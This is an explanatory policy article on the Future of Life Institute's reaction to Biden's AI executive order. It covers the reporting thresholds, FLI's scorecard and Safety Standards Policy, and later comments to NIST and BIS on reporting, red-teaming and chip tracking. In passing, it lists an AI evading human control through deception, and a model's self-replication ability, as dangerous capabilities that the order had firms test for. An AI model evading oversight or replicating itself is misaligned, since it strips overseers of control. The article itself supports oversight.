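# The Future of Life Institute's Response to Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI

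## What the order required, and what FLI had asked for before it

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it instructed federal agencies on subjects from civil rights to the government's own use of AI. One part required private companies training the largest AI models to report on them to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

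The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people had signed by September, according to FLI's press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). When Biden signed the order, FLI described it as "a major first step towards regulation" in its newsletter, *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*. On the day of the signing it also published a scorecard of AI policies and a stricter proposal of its own.

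### Executive orders and the Defense Production Act

A president can issue an executive order without Congress. The order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service, 2021). An order cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Later presidents can revoke it at will. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) gives the example of a 1992 order that made federal contractors tell employees they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009.

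The 2023 order's instructions to agencies needed little beyond the president's ordinary authority, but its reporting requirement placed duties on private firms, a feature that the law firm Morrison Foerster singled out in *The AI Executive Order*. For that requirement, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law of 1950 that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times, and it now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

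The order did not name the provision it was using. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) that it was mainly section 705, partly because the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" follows that section's wording. Section 705 entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, according to PolicyRisk's copy of the statute (*Title 50, §4555*).

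The reporting requirement relied on one of the Defense Production Act's milder powers. Title I of the Act lets a president require companies to prioritize government contracts and, at least on paper, allocate materials and services. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) called compulsion under Title I "orders of magnitude more coercive" than Biden's reporting requirement.

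Even so, Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists doubted that the Act could support the requirement. They argued that Congress meant the law to promote production, not restrict it, and that AI presented no national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments weak, because section 705 does not depend on an emergency and, in their view, safety testing is as much a part of manufacturing as machining is. They were more troubled by the break with past practice. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defense-related industries, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. The 2023 order required reports "on an ongoing basis". As of July 2024, nobody had brought the question to court.

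### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set a reporting requirement for "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and worked across a wide range of contexts. The definition covered only models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to the version it sold.

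Section 4.2 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Any company developing such a model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to describe its current and planned training runs, including their physical and cyber security. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters someone would need to copy to run the model elsewhere) and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously or fail, and what it had done to meet safety objectives.

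The red-teaming reports had to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, which had 270 days to write it. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to replicate itself. Under that wording, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

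The order also required anyone, company or not, who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to disclose its existence, location and computing power. Section 4.2 separately directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud providers under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. American providers would have to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity, and ensure that foreign resellers checked their customers' identities.

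Section 4.2 did not let the government refuse, delay or stop a training run. A company could proceed once it had reported its plans, and it could release a model even after reporting worrying test results. Good Morning America reported that the government could force a company to improve or abandon a product if a safety assessment raised concerns, but section 4.2 contains no such power.

### The thresholds

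The order left the Commerce Department to decide which models and clusters were large enough to count, and set interim thresholds until it did. They used the number of arithmetic operations as a measure of scale:

| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
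| A computing cluster in one data center, with networking above 100 gigabits per second | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

Morrison Foerster noted that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train. That is about 1/318 of the general threshold, but about three times the lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. An administration official reportedly said at a briefing that the general threshold would not cover the models of the day but would probably cover the next generation. A computing cluster would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then a leading AI processor, to reach the cluster threshold, based on the chip speed the firm cites.

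The model and cluster thresholds are easier to judge together. The time a training run takes is the total number of operations divided by the rate at which the cluster performs them. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation the same cluster would take

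10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

So the cluster rule covered facilities that could train a reportable model in roughly a month. A cluster one-tenth the size would have been exempt but could still have reached 10^26 operations in about 290 days at the same utilisation, and the government would have had to learn of that run from the developer. The biological threshold was much lower, at 10^23 operations, which the cluster in the example would pass in about 42 minutes. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build models and clusters just below the thresholds, especially if they did not want to share sensitive information with the government.

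### What FLI had asked for

In the seven months before the signing, FLI asked for much more than reporting. In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, it asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts were to audit compliance. FLI also wanted governments to set up regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, ways to identify AI-generated content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

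Three weeks later FLI turned that list into seven recommendations in its policy paper *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). The one closest to the later order concerned computing power. FLI reasoned that governments can measure and monitor computation more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and that the supply chain for advanced chips is highly centralized. It therefore proposed that governments give a developer access to large amounts of specialized computing power only after the developer had completed a comprehensive risk assessment, and that chip firmware alert regulators to unauthorized runs. Sellers of high-performance hardware and cloud computing would have to verify their customers' identities. An accredited third party would have to certify any high-risk system before deployment. FLI also proposed strict liability, under which developers of general-purpose systems would pay for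 harm even without proof of negligence.

FLI repeated its demand for control through the summer. In May, *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called for audits of a developer's safety and security protocols before large training runs. In July, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said in a statement (Future of Life Institute, 2023) that the federal government should be able to implement a pause. In September, in the press release on the letter's expiry, he asked for leaders who could "steer and halt development when it becomes dangerous".

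The most complete version came six days before the signing, on 24 October, when Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, gave senators five recommendations:

1. Require independent audits and a license before anyone deploys a highly capable general-purpose system, or a narrow one in a high-risk use such as critical infrastructure. The developer would have to prove the system suitable.
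2. Set mandatory cybersecurity standards for developers of advanced AI, and require registration of large training runs and of large purchases or leases of computing hardware.
3. Create a central federal authority to monitor, evaluate and regulate general-purpose AI.
4. Make developers of advanced general-purpose systems liable for the harm they cause, and clarify that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for users' content, does not cover AI output.
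5. Increase federal funding for research on AI safety and on measuring AI risks.

The first recommendation was stricter for what Tegmark called uncontrollable AI, meaning systems far beyond human ability at almost every mental task. Under it, nobody should receive a license to develop such systems until adequate protocols were certain to be in place.

A day later FLI and Encode Justice, a youth movement, wrote to eight members of Congress. Their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), backed a tiered federal licensing regime similar to one that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. The most capable models would face the strictest scrutiny. Before an advanced system could go into use, its developer would have to show that it was safe, fair and reliable and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks. The two groups also asked for a federal body to run the regime,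 efforts toward binding international agreements, and a larger role for civil society and the public in making AI policy.

### How much of this the order delivered

| FLI's request | What the order did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of large training runs and computing hardware | Required reports on both above the thresholds | Largely |
| Cybersecurity standards for developers | Made developers describe their protections, without setting a minimum | In part |
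| Identity checks on buyers of computing power | Called for rules on foreign cloud customers only | In part |
| Independent audits | Called for guidance on testing and auditing, and for reports of developers' own results | In part |
| Standards for identifying AI-generated content | Committed the government to help develop labeling | In part |
| More public money for safety research | Directed work on government testing tools, within existing budgets | In part |
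| International rules | Promised work with other countries on a common framework, with no binding agreement | In part |
| A central AI regulator | Divided the work among existing departments | No |
| Liability for developers | Created none | No |
| Licensing, or risk assessment as a condition of access to computing power | Required neither | No |
| A pause, or the power to impose one | Provided neither | No |

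Registration was the closest match, with one difference. Tegmark wanted anyone leasing large amounts of hardware to register, whereas section 4.2 required whoever acquired, developed or possessed a cluster to report it. An American company renting machines for a very large training run would still have had to report the run.

The overlap is weak evidence that FLI influenced the order. The White House had been preparing the order since at least August, and Tegmark's statement and the Encode Justice letter appeared within a week of the signing, too late to have shaped much of it.

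The largest omissions also had a legal cause. Bullock and colleagues looked for existing presidential powers that could support a full system of tracking and licensing for advanced AI, and concluded that such a system would almost certainly need new legislation. Section 705 allowed the government to collect information and do little else. Nor could an executive order rewrite Section 230. FLI had addressed its October requests to Congress, which could grant them, so their absence from the order does not show that the White House had considered and rejected them.

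## What FLI welcomed and what it found missing

FLI called the order a "major first step" in one sentence of its October 2023 newsletter, adding only that the order directed "actions intended to mitigate present and future harms from AI". The sentence was part of a list of the month's news, and FLI did not name any of the order's provisions. In its next newsletter, *Save the EU AI Act*, FLI announced the scorecard but added nothing about the order. FLI does not appear to have issued a separate statement on the signing.

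Many others called the order a first step. Public Citizen, in *Biden's New Executive Order Is a Commendable First Step In Regulating AI*, called it vital but "only a first step". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told reporters it was "a good step forward" that needed legislation to follow, according to The Washington Times (2023). The phrase is therefore weak evidence of what FLI thought of the order's contents, and the scorecard is a better guide.

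### How the order scored

FLI's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy*, dated 30 October 2023 and last updated on 6 November, compared 17 proposals for governing AI using the same 12 yes-or-no questions. FLI focused on concrete, enforceable requirements because it expected competition between companies to make voluntary guidelines ineffective. The order received six ticks and six crosses.

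The table compares the order with four other entries. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the company's own set of safety rules, and the UK government's paper, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, described practices for AI companies. These two share a column because their marks were identical. The EU entry is a compromise version of the AI Act, which was still under negotiation, and the SSP is FLI's own Safety Standards Policy.

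| FLI's question | RSP and UK paper | Biden's order | EU compromise | FLI's SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes specific safety measures, binding or not? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requires registration? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requires third-party safety audits? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Makes developers demonstrate safety? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sets quantitative risk bounds? | No | No | No | Yes |
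| Sets liability for harm? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Limits computing power? | No | No | No | No |
| Covers open-source models? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers large language models? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers military AI? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Calls for an international regulator? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids calling for AI to replace humanity? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ticks** | **5 each** | **6** | **8** | **11** |

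FLI did not print totals, and adding up the ticks treats every question as equally important. A French proposal for revising the EU AI Act also received six ticks, for example, but for very different measures. It included audits and put the burden of proof on developers, while exempting open-source models, large language models and military AI. China's AI policy received seven ticks, the same six as Biden's order plus one for liability.

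Registration was the only criterion on which the order earned a tick and the RSP and the UK paper did not. FLI defined it as a duty to record and submit specific details about a system before training and deployment. The order legally required companies to report, whereas FLI complained that the RSP let Anthropic continue development for as long as Anthropic itself considered that safe. This difference matters more than a lead of one tick suggests, because FLI was looking for enforceable rules and the reporting duty was the only one it found in the order. Four of the order's other five ticks were for not exempting three kinds of AI and not proposing to replace humanity. The fifth was for safety measures, which did not have to be binding to earn the tick.

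The registration tick is also the only sign in these documents that FLI counted the reporting requirement in the order's favor. FLI did not explain why registration was valuable on its own. A commenter on *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a blog post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, offered one reason, which is that officials can more easily write further rules using terms such as "model weights" and "compute thresholds" once official documents define them.

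### The six crosses

FLI gave a tick for third-party audits only where a developer had to undergo a systematic, independent examination. The order told NIST to start work on guidance for auditing AI, but it did not require any company to undergo an audit. NIST's standards were also voluntary, although the Arms Control Association, in *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety*, expected the industry to adopt them widely. FLI wanted national authorities to examine the developer's cybersecurity and the model's safety, testing the model both with and without access to its internal workings.

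On the burden of proof, FLI asked whether developers had to provide evidence that a system was safe before they trained and deployed it. The order required companies to disclose test results, but not to persuade anyone that the results were good enough.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo implied that the government would go further, telling CNBC that companies would have to disclose their precautions and "allow us to judge whether that's enough". Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, found that experts disagreed about what this meant. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, believed the government would use the Defense Production Act to block an unsafe model or even order its deletion. Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it "totally unclear" what would follow a failed test. Charles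 Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, said using the Act against developers of unsafe models would be "a stretch".

FLI's cross is justified even on Hammond's reading, under which the government could intervene after a worrying report. Officials would still have to find a reason to stop the model, whereas FLI wanted the developer to have to justify it before they allowed it.

**Quantitative risk bounds** are numerical limits on risk, such as a maximum acceptable probability that a system causes a major accident. FLI took the idea from the regulation of aircraft, nuclear power and medicine, and wanted the probabilities to account for deliberate attacks. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations measures computation, not the chance of harm.

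This demand would have been hard to meet in 2023. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, told Henshall that experts did not yet know how to define which models were dangerous enough to report. Estimating the probability that one would cause a disaster is even harder. FLI also graded its own proposal generously on this point. The scorecard's definition requires a policy that "defines numerical thresholds or limits" on risk, but the SSP leaves the choice of numbers to regulators.

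**Liability.** The order created no new liability for developers. The SSP would make them liable for harm to which their models contributed directly or indirectly, including harm from modified versions and from models whose weights had leaked or been stolen. Systems in the lowest risk category would be exempt. Mowshowitz, who broadly supported the order, also remarked that it lacked liability and licensing provisions.

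FLI used "**compute limits**" to mean a cap on how much computing power an AI system may use. The order's thresholds determined who had to report, and a company that reported could train a model of any size. The SSP's only cross is in this column, probably because its thresholds trigger stricter duties but don't set a maximum either.

FLI wanted a global organization with authority over AI safety, perhaps one like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In section 11 of the order, Biden told the State Department to lead efforts toward "a strong international framework" for AI and to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had already made.

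### The tick for military AI

The order's tick for covering military AI is doubtful. FLI gave it to proposals that did "not exempt military training and deployment" from their requirements, but several parts of the order did make such exemptions:

- Section 4.1 excluded AI used in national security systems from the red-teaming guidelines.
- Section 4.8 left military and intelligence uses to a separate National Security Memorandum, which officials had 270 days to draft.
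- Section 10.1 excluded national security systems from the main guidance on the government's own use of AI.

The order as a whole treated military AI separately, though its reporting requirement gives some support for the tick. Section 4.2 contained no military exemption, so a company training a very large model for the Pentagon would have had to report it. But the duty to report models applied only to companies, so a government agency training its own model would not have had to report it. With a cross in this column, the order's total would fall to five, level with the RSP and the UK paper, although it would still be the only one of the three with a registration requirement.

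The tick for open-source models is easier to defend, because section 4.2 applied whether or not a developer planned to publish a model's weights. Biden asked in section 4.6 for a public consultation on the risks and benefits of openly available weights, and for recommendations on possible regulation, but he did not exempt such models in the meantime.

FLI's source may explain the military tick. The scorecard's entry for the order links to a White House fact sheet, which was less precise than the order itself. The fact sheet said companies "must share the results of all red-team safety tests", a line the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted in *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI*, but the order limited which tests they had to report. FLI may also have read the full order, since the text was available before the update of 6 November, but it did not change the link.

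### FLI's alternative: the Safety Standards Policy

FLI published the SSP in the same document as the scorecard. It borrowed the idea of four AI Safety Levels from Anthropic's RSP and attached legal requirements to them. A system can reach a level through its capabilities alone or, at the top two levels, through the amount of computation used to train it alone.

| Level | What triggers it | Before training | Before release |
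|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible potential for harm, as with a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Early signs of dangerous capabilities, too unreliable to be useful | Registration with a national authority | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 3 | 10^26 operations, or potential for major harm | A national authority approves a safety plan | National authorities approve an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a permitted level |
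| 4 | 10^27 operations, or potential to enable artificial general intelligence (AGI) | An international agency approves a safety plan | The agency certifies a formal proof that the model meets its safety specifications |

FLI defined AGI as AI that can do all economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human expert. The developer of a level 4 system would have to prove, among other things, that it was controllable, was aligned with human values and had a shutdown mechanism that nobody could remove. Until the international agency existed, level 4 systems would need approval from the UN Security Council. FLI did not discuss the veto this would have given each of the council's five permanent members, including China and Russia, over American companies' projects.

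Capability triggers gave the SSP a wider reach than the order. According to Henshall, the research organization Epoch estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations. Under the SSP, GPT-4 could still have faced registration and audits if it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities. The international agency could also lower the compute triggers as better algorithms let developers achieve more with less computation.

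FLI wanted an immediate pause on every system that did not meet these standards while governments wrote the standards into law. It argued that the public would lose little, because the benefits most people wanted, such as better medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, did not depend on AGI. It conceded that the framework would "require more specification".

### One training run under both regimes

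An American company planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would use about ten times as much computation as Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch also found that the computation used to train AI models had been doubling every six months. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so at that pace runs of this size would arrive about 20 months after GPT-4.

The run is twice the order's general threshold, so the company has to report its plans and can then begin. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the order's reporting threshold takes about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so it would finish this run in about 58 days.

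Section 4.2 requires the company to report the results of its red-teaming. If they show that the model would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company has to disclose that and describe anything it has done to reduce the danger, but it could still release the model under section 4.2.

Under the SSP, 2 × 10^26 operations falls between the level 3 and level 4 triggers. Unless the model's expected capabilities put it in level 4, a national authority must approve the company's safety plan before the 58 days of training can start. Before release, the company must submit an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below the permitted level. Authorities must approve that assessment wherever people can use the model, which could mean dozens of countries for an online service. Given the test result above, the company would have to fix the problem or persuade regulators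 that the remaining risk was acceptable. If the model later contributed to an attack, the company would be liable.

The difference was even greater in November 2023, because the United States had no authority that could approve a safety plan and FLI wanted systems that did not meet its standards to pause until the rules were in place. The company could have started its run under the order, but under FLI's policy it would have had to wait until Congress created a regulator.

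### Marcus and NetChoice

Marcus reached much the same judgment as FLI. He had read only the fact sheet when he called the order "a great start that perhaps doesn't go far enough". He noticed that companies would apparently have to share only their own test results, and that they could still release a product with clear risks after telling the government. Section 4.2 confirms both points. He wanted independent scientists to review AI products, in a process like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medicines.

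FLI also based its proposal on the FDA, but its test for approval differed from Marcus's. Marcus stressed that the FDA looks for evidence that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. For level 3 systems, the SSP set a ceiling on risk and did not mention benefits, so a model's usefulness would not have affected whether it passed. FLI had been closer to Marcus's approach in a joint letter with Encode Justice, published five days earlier, in which the two groups asked for developers to show that likely benefits outweighed risks.

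Marcus also raised an objection missing from FLI's scorecard. The engineer Missy Cummings had pointed out to him that the reporting requirement covered only foundation models. Many dangerous systems, such as the software in some driverless cars, need not use one. FLI asked whether each proposal exempted large language models, but not whether it covered little besides them.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, thought the order already went too far. It called the order a "knee-jerk reaction to wrap AI in red tape", as The Washington Times reported, and warned that regulation could slow American innovation and help China. It wanted the government to enforce existing laws better.

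This exaggerated what the order immediately required of AI developers. According to Henshall, no model had yet passed the general threshold, and Mowshowitz argued that writing a report would cost little compared with the computing power for such a large run. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a more persuasive case about what might come later. He feared that agencies would turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI".

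The order gave Thierer some grounds for fearing binding rules. Section 4.3 told officials to write AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and then to take steps to make suitable parts of them mandatory. FLI, which had called the order a step towards regulation, wanted the kind of rules he feared. But the guidelines were for the owners and operators of infrastructure, so they could not lead to the audits, safety approvals or liability that FLI wanted for the companies building the most powerful models.

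## FLI's attempt to strengthen the reporting rule in 2024

The 2023 order left much of the detail to two agencies. NIST had to write guidance on testing and managing risk, and BIS had to write a lasting version of the reporting requirement. Both asked for public comments in the year after the signing, and FLI sent recommendations to each.

### Advice to NIST

FLI wrote to NIST on 21 February 2024, in *FLI Response to NIST* (Future of Life Institute, 2024). NIST already had a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and was preparing a companion for generative AI. FLI mainly objected that the framework set no limit on acceptable risk. A company could identify a serious danger, decide it was tolerable, record the decision and still comply, even if the people exposed to the danger would have disagreed.

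FLI wanted NIST to set minimum red lines and encourage companies to add their own before each assessment. A company whose project crossed one would have to halt the project or fix the problem. The red lines would cover catastrophic harm and large-scale fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. Because NIST could not force anyone to follow its standards, FLI suggested that the agency evaluate companies and certify those that complied, though a company could still have declined to take part.

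FLI argued that developers should bear most of the responsibility because they know how they trained a system and where it is weak, and often keep that information secret. Developers are also few, so regulators can monitor them more easily than they can monitor millions of users. FLI still wanted users and the businesses that deploy AI to be liable for misuse or harmful modifications.

FLI asked for external red-teaming of every dual-use foundation model, preferably by the government. Where that was not feasible, FLI wanted NIST to set criteria for the expertise and independence of outside testers, since a developer that picks its own testers has a conflict of interest. Testers would get the exact model the company planned to release, the results of its internal tests, and more access than ordinary customers, who can only type prompts and read the answers. To protect trade secrets, they could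 work at the company's premises under nondisclosure agreements.

FLI also asked for specific guidance on evaluating the risks of models with openly available weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards fairly easily with a little further training. FLI did not ask NIST to advise against publishing such models.

FLI's most radical request was for NIST to change "and" to "or" in the definition of a dual-use foundation model. The order defined such a model as one that was large, trained on broad data, widely applicable *and* good at seriously dangerous tasks. With "or", a small, specialized model that could help someone build a weapon would have qualified, but so would any large general-purpose model, even if nobody had found it dangerous. FLI defended the wider definition by arguing that such models often have abilities that nobody notices at first. The change would have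 widened NIST's guidance but not changed who had to report, which depended on the compute thresholds.

The response also gives more reason to doubt the scorecard's tick for military AI. FLI now acknowledged that the order exempted military and national security AI "from most of its provisions", and asked NIST to cover these systems anyway.

### The rule BIS proposed

BIS first collected information under the order through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. That was 88 days after the signing, just inside the order's 90-day limit. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024), which would have worked as follows:

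1. Every January, April, July and October, a company emails BIS about any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds, including those it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them. It has seven days to answer requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new above the thresholds confirms this each quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row it can stop.

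So a company planning a training run for September would have had to report it by 15 April. BIS could also ask for information on safety or national security beyond the subjects the order listed.

BIS kept the main numbers but changed several of the terms around them:

| Subject | Order's interim terms | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations to train the model | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
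| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | The same, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster networking | Above 100 gigabits per second | Above 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |
| Who reports models | Companies | Any US person, including individuals and universities |

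Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. Manufacturers sometimes advertise a speed that assumes sparsity and is twice the ordinary speed, so excluding it could double the number of chips a cluster needed to qualify. The faster networking requirement also narrowed the rule. Dropping the single-site condition widened it, since a company could no longer avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two buildings. The switch from counting a model's total computation to counting a single training run's may have opened a loophole. A developer that trained one model in two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations each would have exceeded the order's threshold, but could have argued that neither run exceeded the one BIS proposed.

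The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule in terms of military supply. It reasoned that defense manufacturers would need advanced AI, so the government had to know who was building it, whether it was reliable and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage it. The government could then decide whether to "stimulate development". This was a useful argument against critics who said Congress had meant the Defense Production Act to promote production. In a BIS press release, Under Secretary Alan Estevez presented the rule as an extension of the bureau's long history of industry surveys.

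BIS expected zero to 15 companies, all well-resourced, to exceed the thresholds. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and BIS never finalized it, so the quarterly reporting system never came into force.

### FLI's comment

FLI submitted its comments on 11 October 2024, the deadline. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) called the proposal "a promising first step" and made five recommendations. They focused on whether the government could trust and interpret what companies told it, and none would have let BIS block a model.

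FLI wanted each company's first report to cover all its relevant past work and its current safety and security practices, with later reports describing changes. Officials could make little sense of a quarterly report on new activity without knowing what the company had done before. FLI also wanted companies to tell BIS within one week if a model showed a dangerous ability that nobody could reasonably have expected from their reported plans.

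FLI asked for the raw data from red-teaming, including anomalous results that testers might discard as one-offs. If a company could not share the raw data, FLI wanted at least the range and distribution. Chaudhry gave the example of 100 biology experts who try to get a model's help with a biological weapon. On average the model improves their chances by 10% over other methods, but ten of them get a 20% improvement and ten get none. Reporting only the average would hide the ten cases that matter most, since a single attack could be catastrophic.

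Companies would also have had to send anonymous profiles of their testers, covering expertise, experience, type of employer and conflicts of interest. A reassuring result means less if the people who tested a model for biological weapons risks knew little biology, or if they stood to profit from its release. Requiring profiles was a weaker measure than the independent red-teaming FLI had asked NIST to require, but it would have shown BIS how independent the testing was.

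Employees are likely to be the first to see a dangerous ability, and may fear retaliation if they raise it internally. FLI wanted them to have a confidential channel for contacting BIS anonymously. This would help if a company misled the government, or if its researchers honestly disagreed about a result and the official report gave only one view. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, also proposed a voluntary route for staff and third parties.

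FLI wanted BIS to register large clusters and the individual chips inside them. Chipmakers would report large sales, cloud providers would report the chips in their data centers, and AI developers would report which hardware they had used. BIS could then compare these reports. If a cloud provider reported 60,000 advanced chips in use by a company that had announced no large training run, officials would know whom to question. FLI also wanted identity checks on American customers who rented substantial computing power. The order had required these checks only for foreign customers.

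For the registry, FLI adopted the order's definition of a large cluster, including the single-site condition that BIS had proposed to drop. On that point its registry would have been narrower than the BIS rule. In a footnote, however, FLI suggested that 10^19 operations per second might be a better threshold than 10^20, because it was roughly the speed needed to complete a 10^26 run in one quarter. That is correct for chips running at full speed. At 40% utilisation, the required speed is

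10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 7.9 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second.

A threshold of about 3 × 10^19 would therefore have met FLI's aim under realistic conditions, but FLI was right that the existing threshold was too high to do so.

FLI wanted chip sellers to start by asking customers where their chips were. Within a year, sellers would check the answers by measuring how quickly a chip responded to a coded message from a computer at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,500 km from that computer.

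FLI also wanted BIS to require more security features in export-controlled chips within one or two years, such as running only approved firmware, though it conceded that the order might not give BIS the authority to do so. It noted that these features could later support licenses that expired or that an authority could revoke if a user broke the rules. FLI had asked for control over access to computing power since 2023. It now proposed building some of the technical means for that control into a reporting system, as opponents of the order had feared.

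### The Chamber of Commerce and MIRI

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, wanted reports once a year. BIS had estimated that its rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. The Chamber divided this by 15 companies and called the result, 333 hours each, the maximum BIS expected. It is the minimum average, because fewer companies would have meant more hours each, such as 1,000 if there were five. The Chamber's members told it that the estimate was too low, since engineers, safety testers, business forecasters and lawyers would all have to contribute.

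The Chamber reasonably asked for clearer instructions, for example on whether a company had to report the same cluster again every quarter. But annual reports would have defeated much of the rule's purpose. A company with a cluster at the threshold could plan, start and finish a reportable training run in a few months, and the government might have learned of it only afterwards.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI, thought quarterly reports were about right. MIRI (2024) also wanted companies to notify BIS promptly, perhaps within a business week, of important unexpected developments or changes of plan. Otherwise a laboratory could file a report and then start a risky training run. FLI's one-week rule covered surprising abilities in a model, but not a sudden decision to train one.

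| | Regular reports | Between reports |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Quarterly | Answers to its questions |
| FLI | Quarterly, with more detail | Unforeseen abilities, within a week |
| MIRI | Quarterly, more often if training runs got shorter | Unexpected developments and changes of plan, promptly |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Annual | No proposal |

MIRI was also more open about what reporting might lead to. It said the information could help the government "prevent or halt dangerous AI development", and it wanted companies to explain how they would shut down a cluster in an emergency.

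Two other nonprofits supported the proposal. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) that it valued the visibility the proposal would give the government. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy urged Congress to authorize the requirements explicitly, which was good advice because a president cannot revoke a statute.

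### Whether a compute threshold works

FLI, MIRI and the Chamber all left the figure of 10^26 operations in place for the time being. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, had objected to the whole approach in 2023. He argued that computing keeps getting cheaper, so small companies without compliance departments would eventually reach any fixed threshold. He also expected reporting duties to grow heavier, and wanted the government to regulate applications of AI instead.

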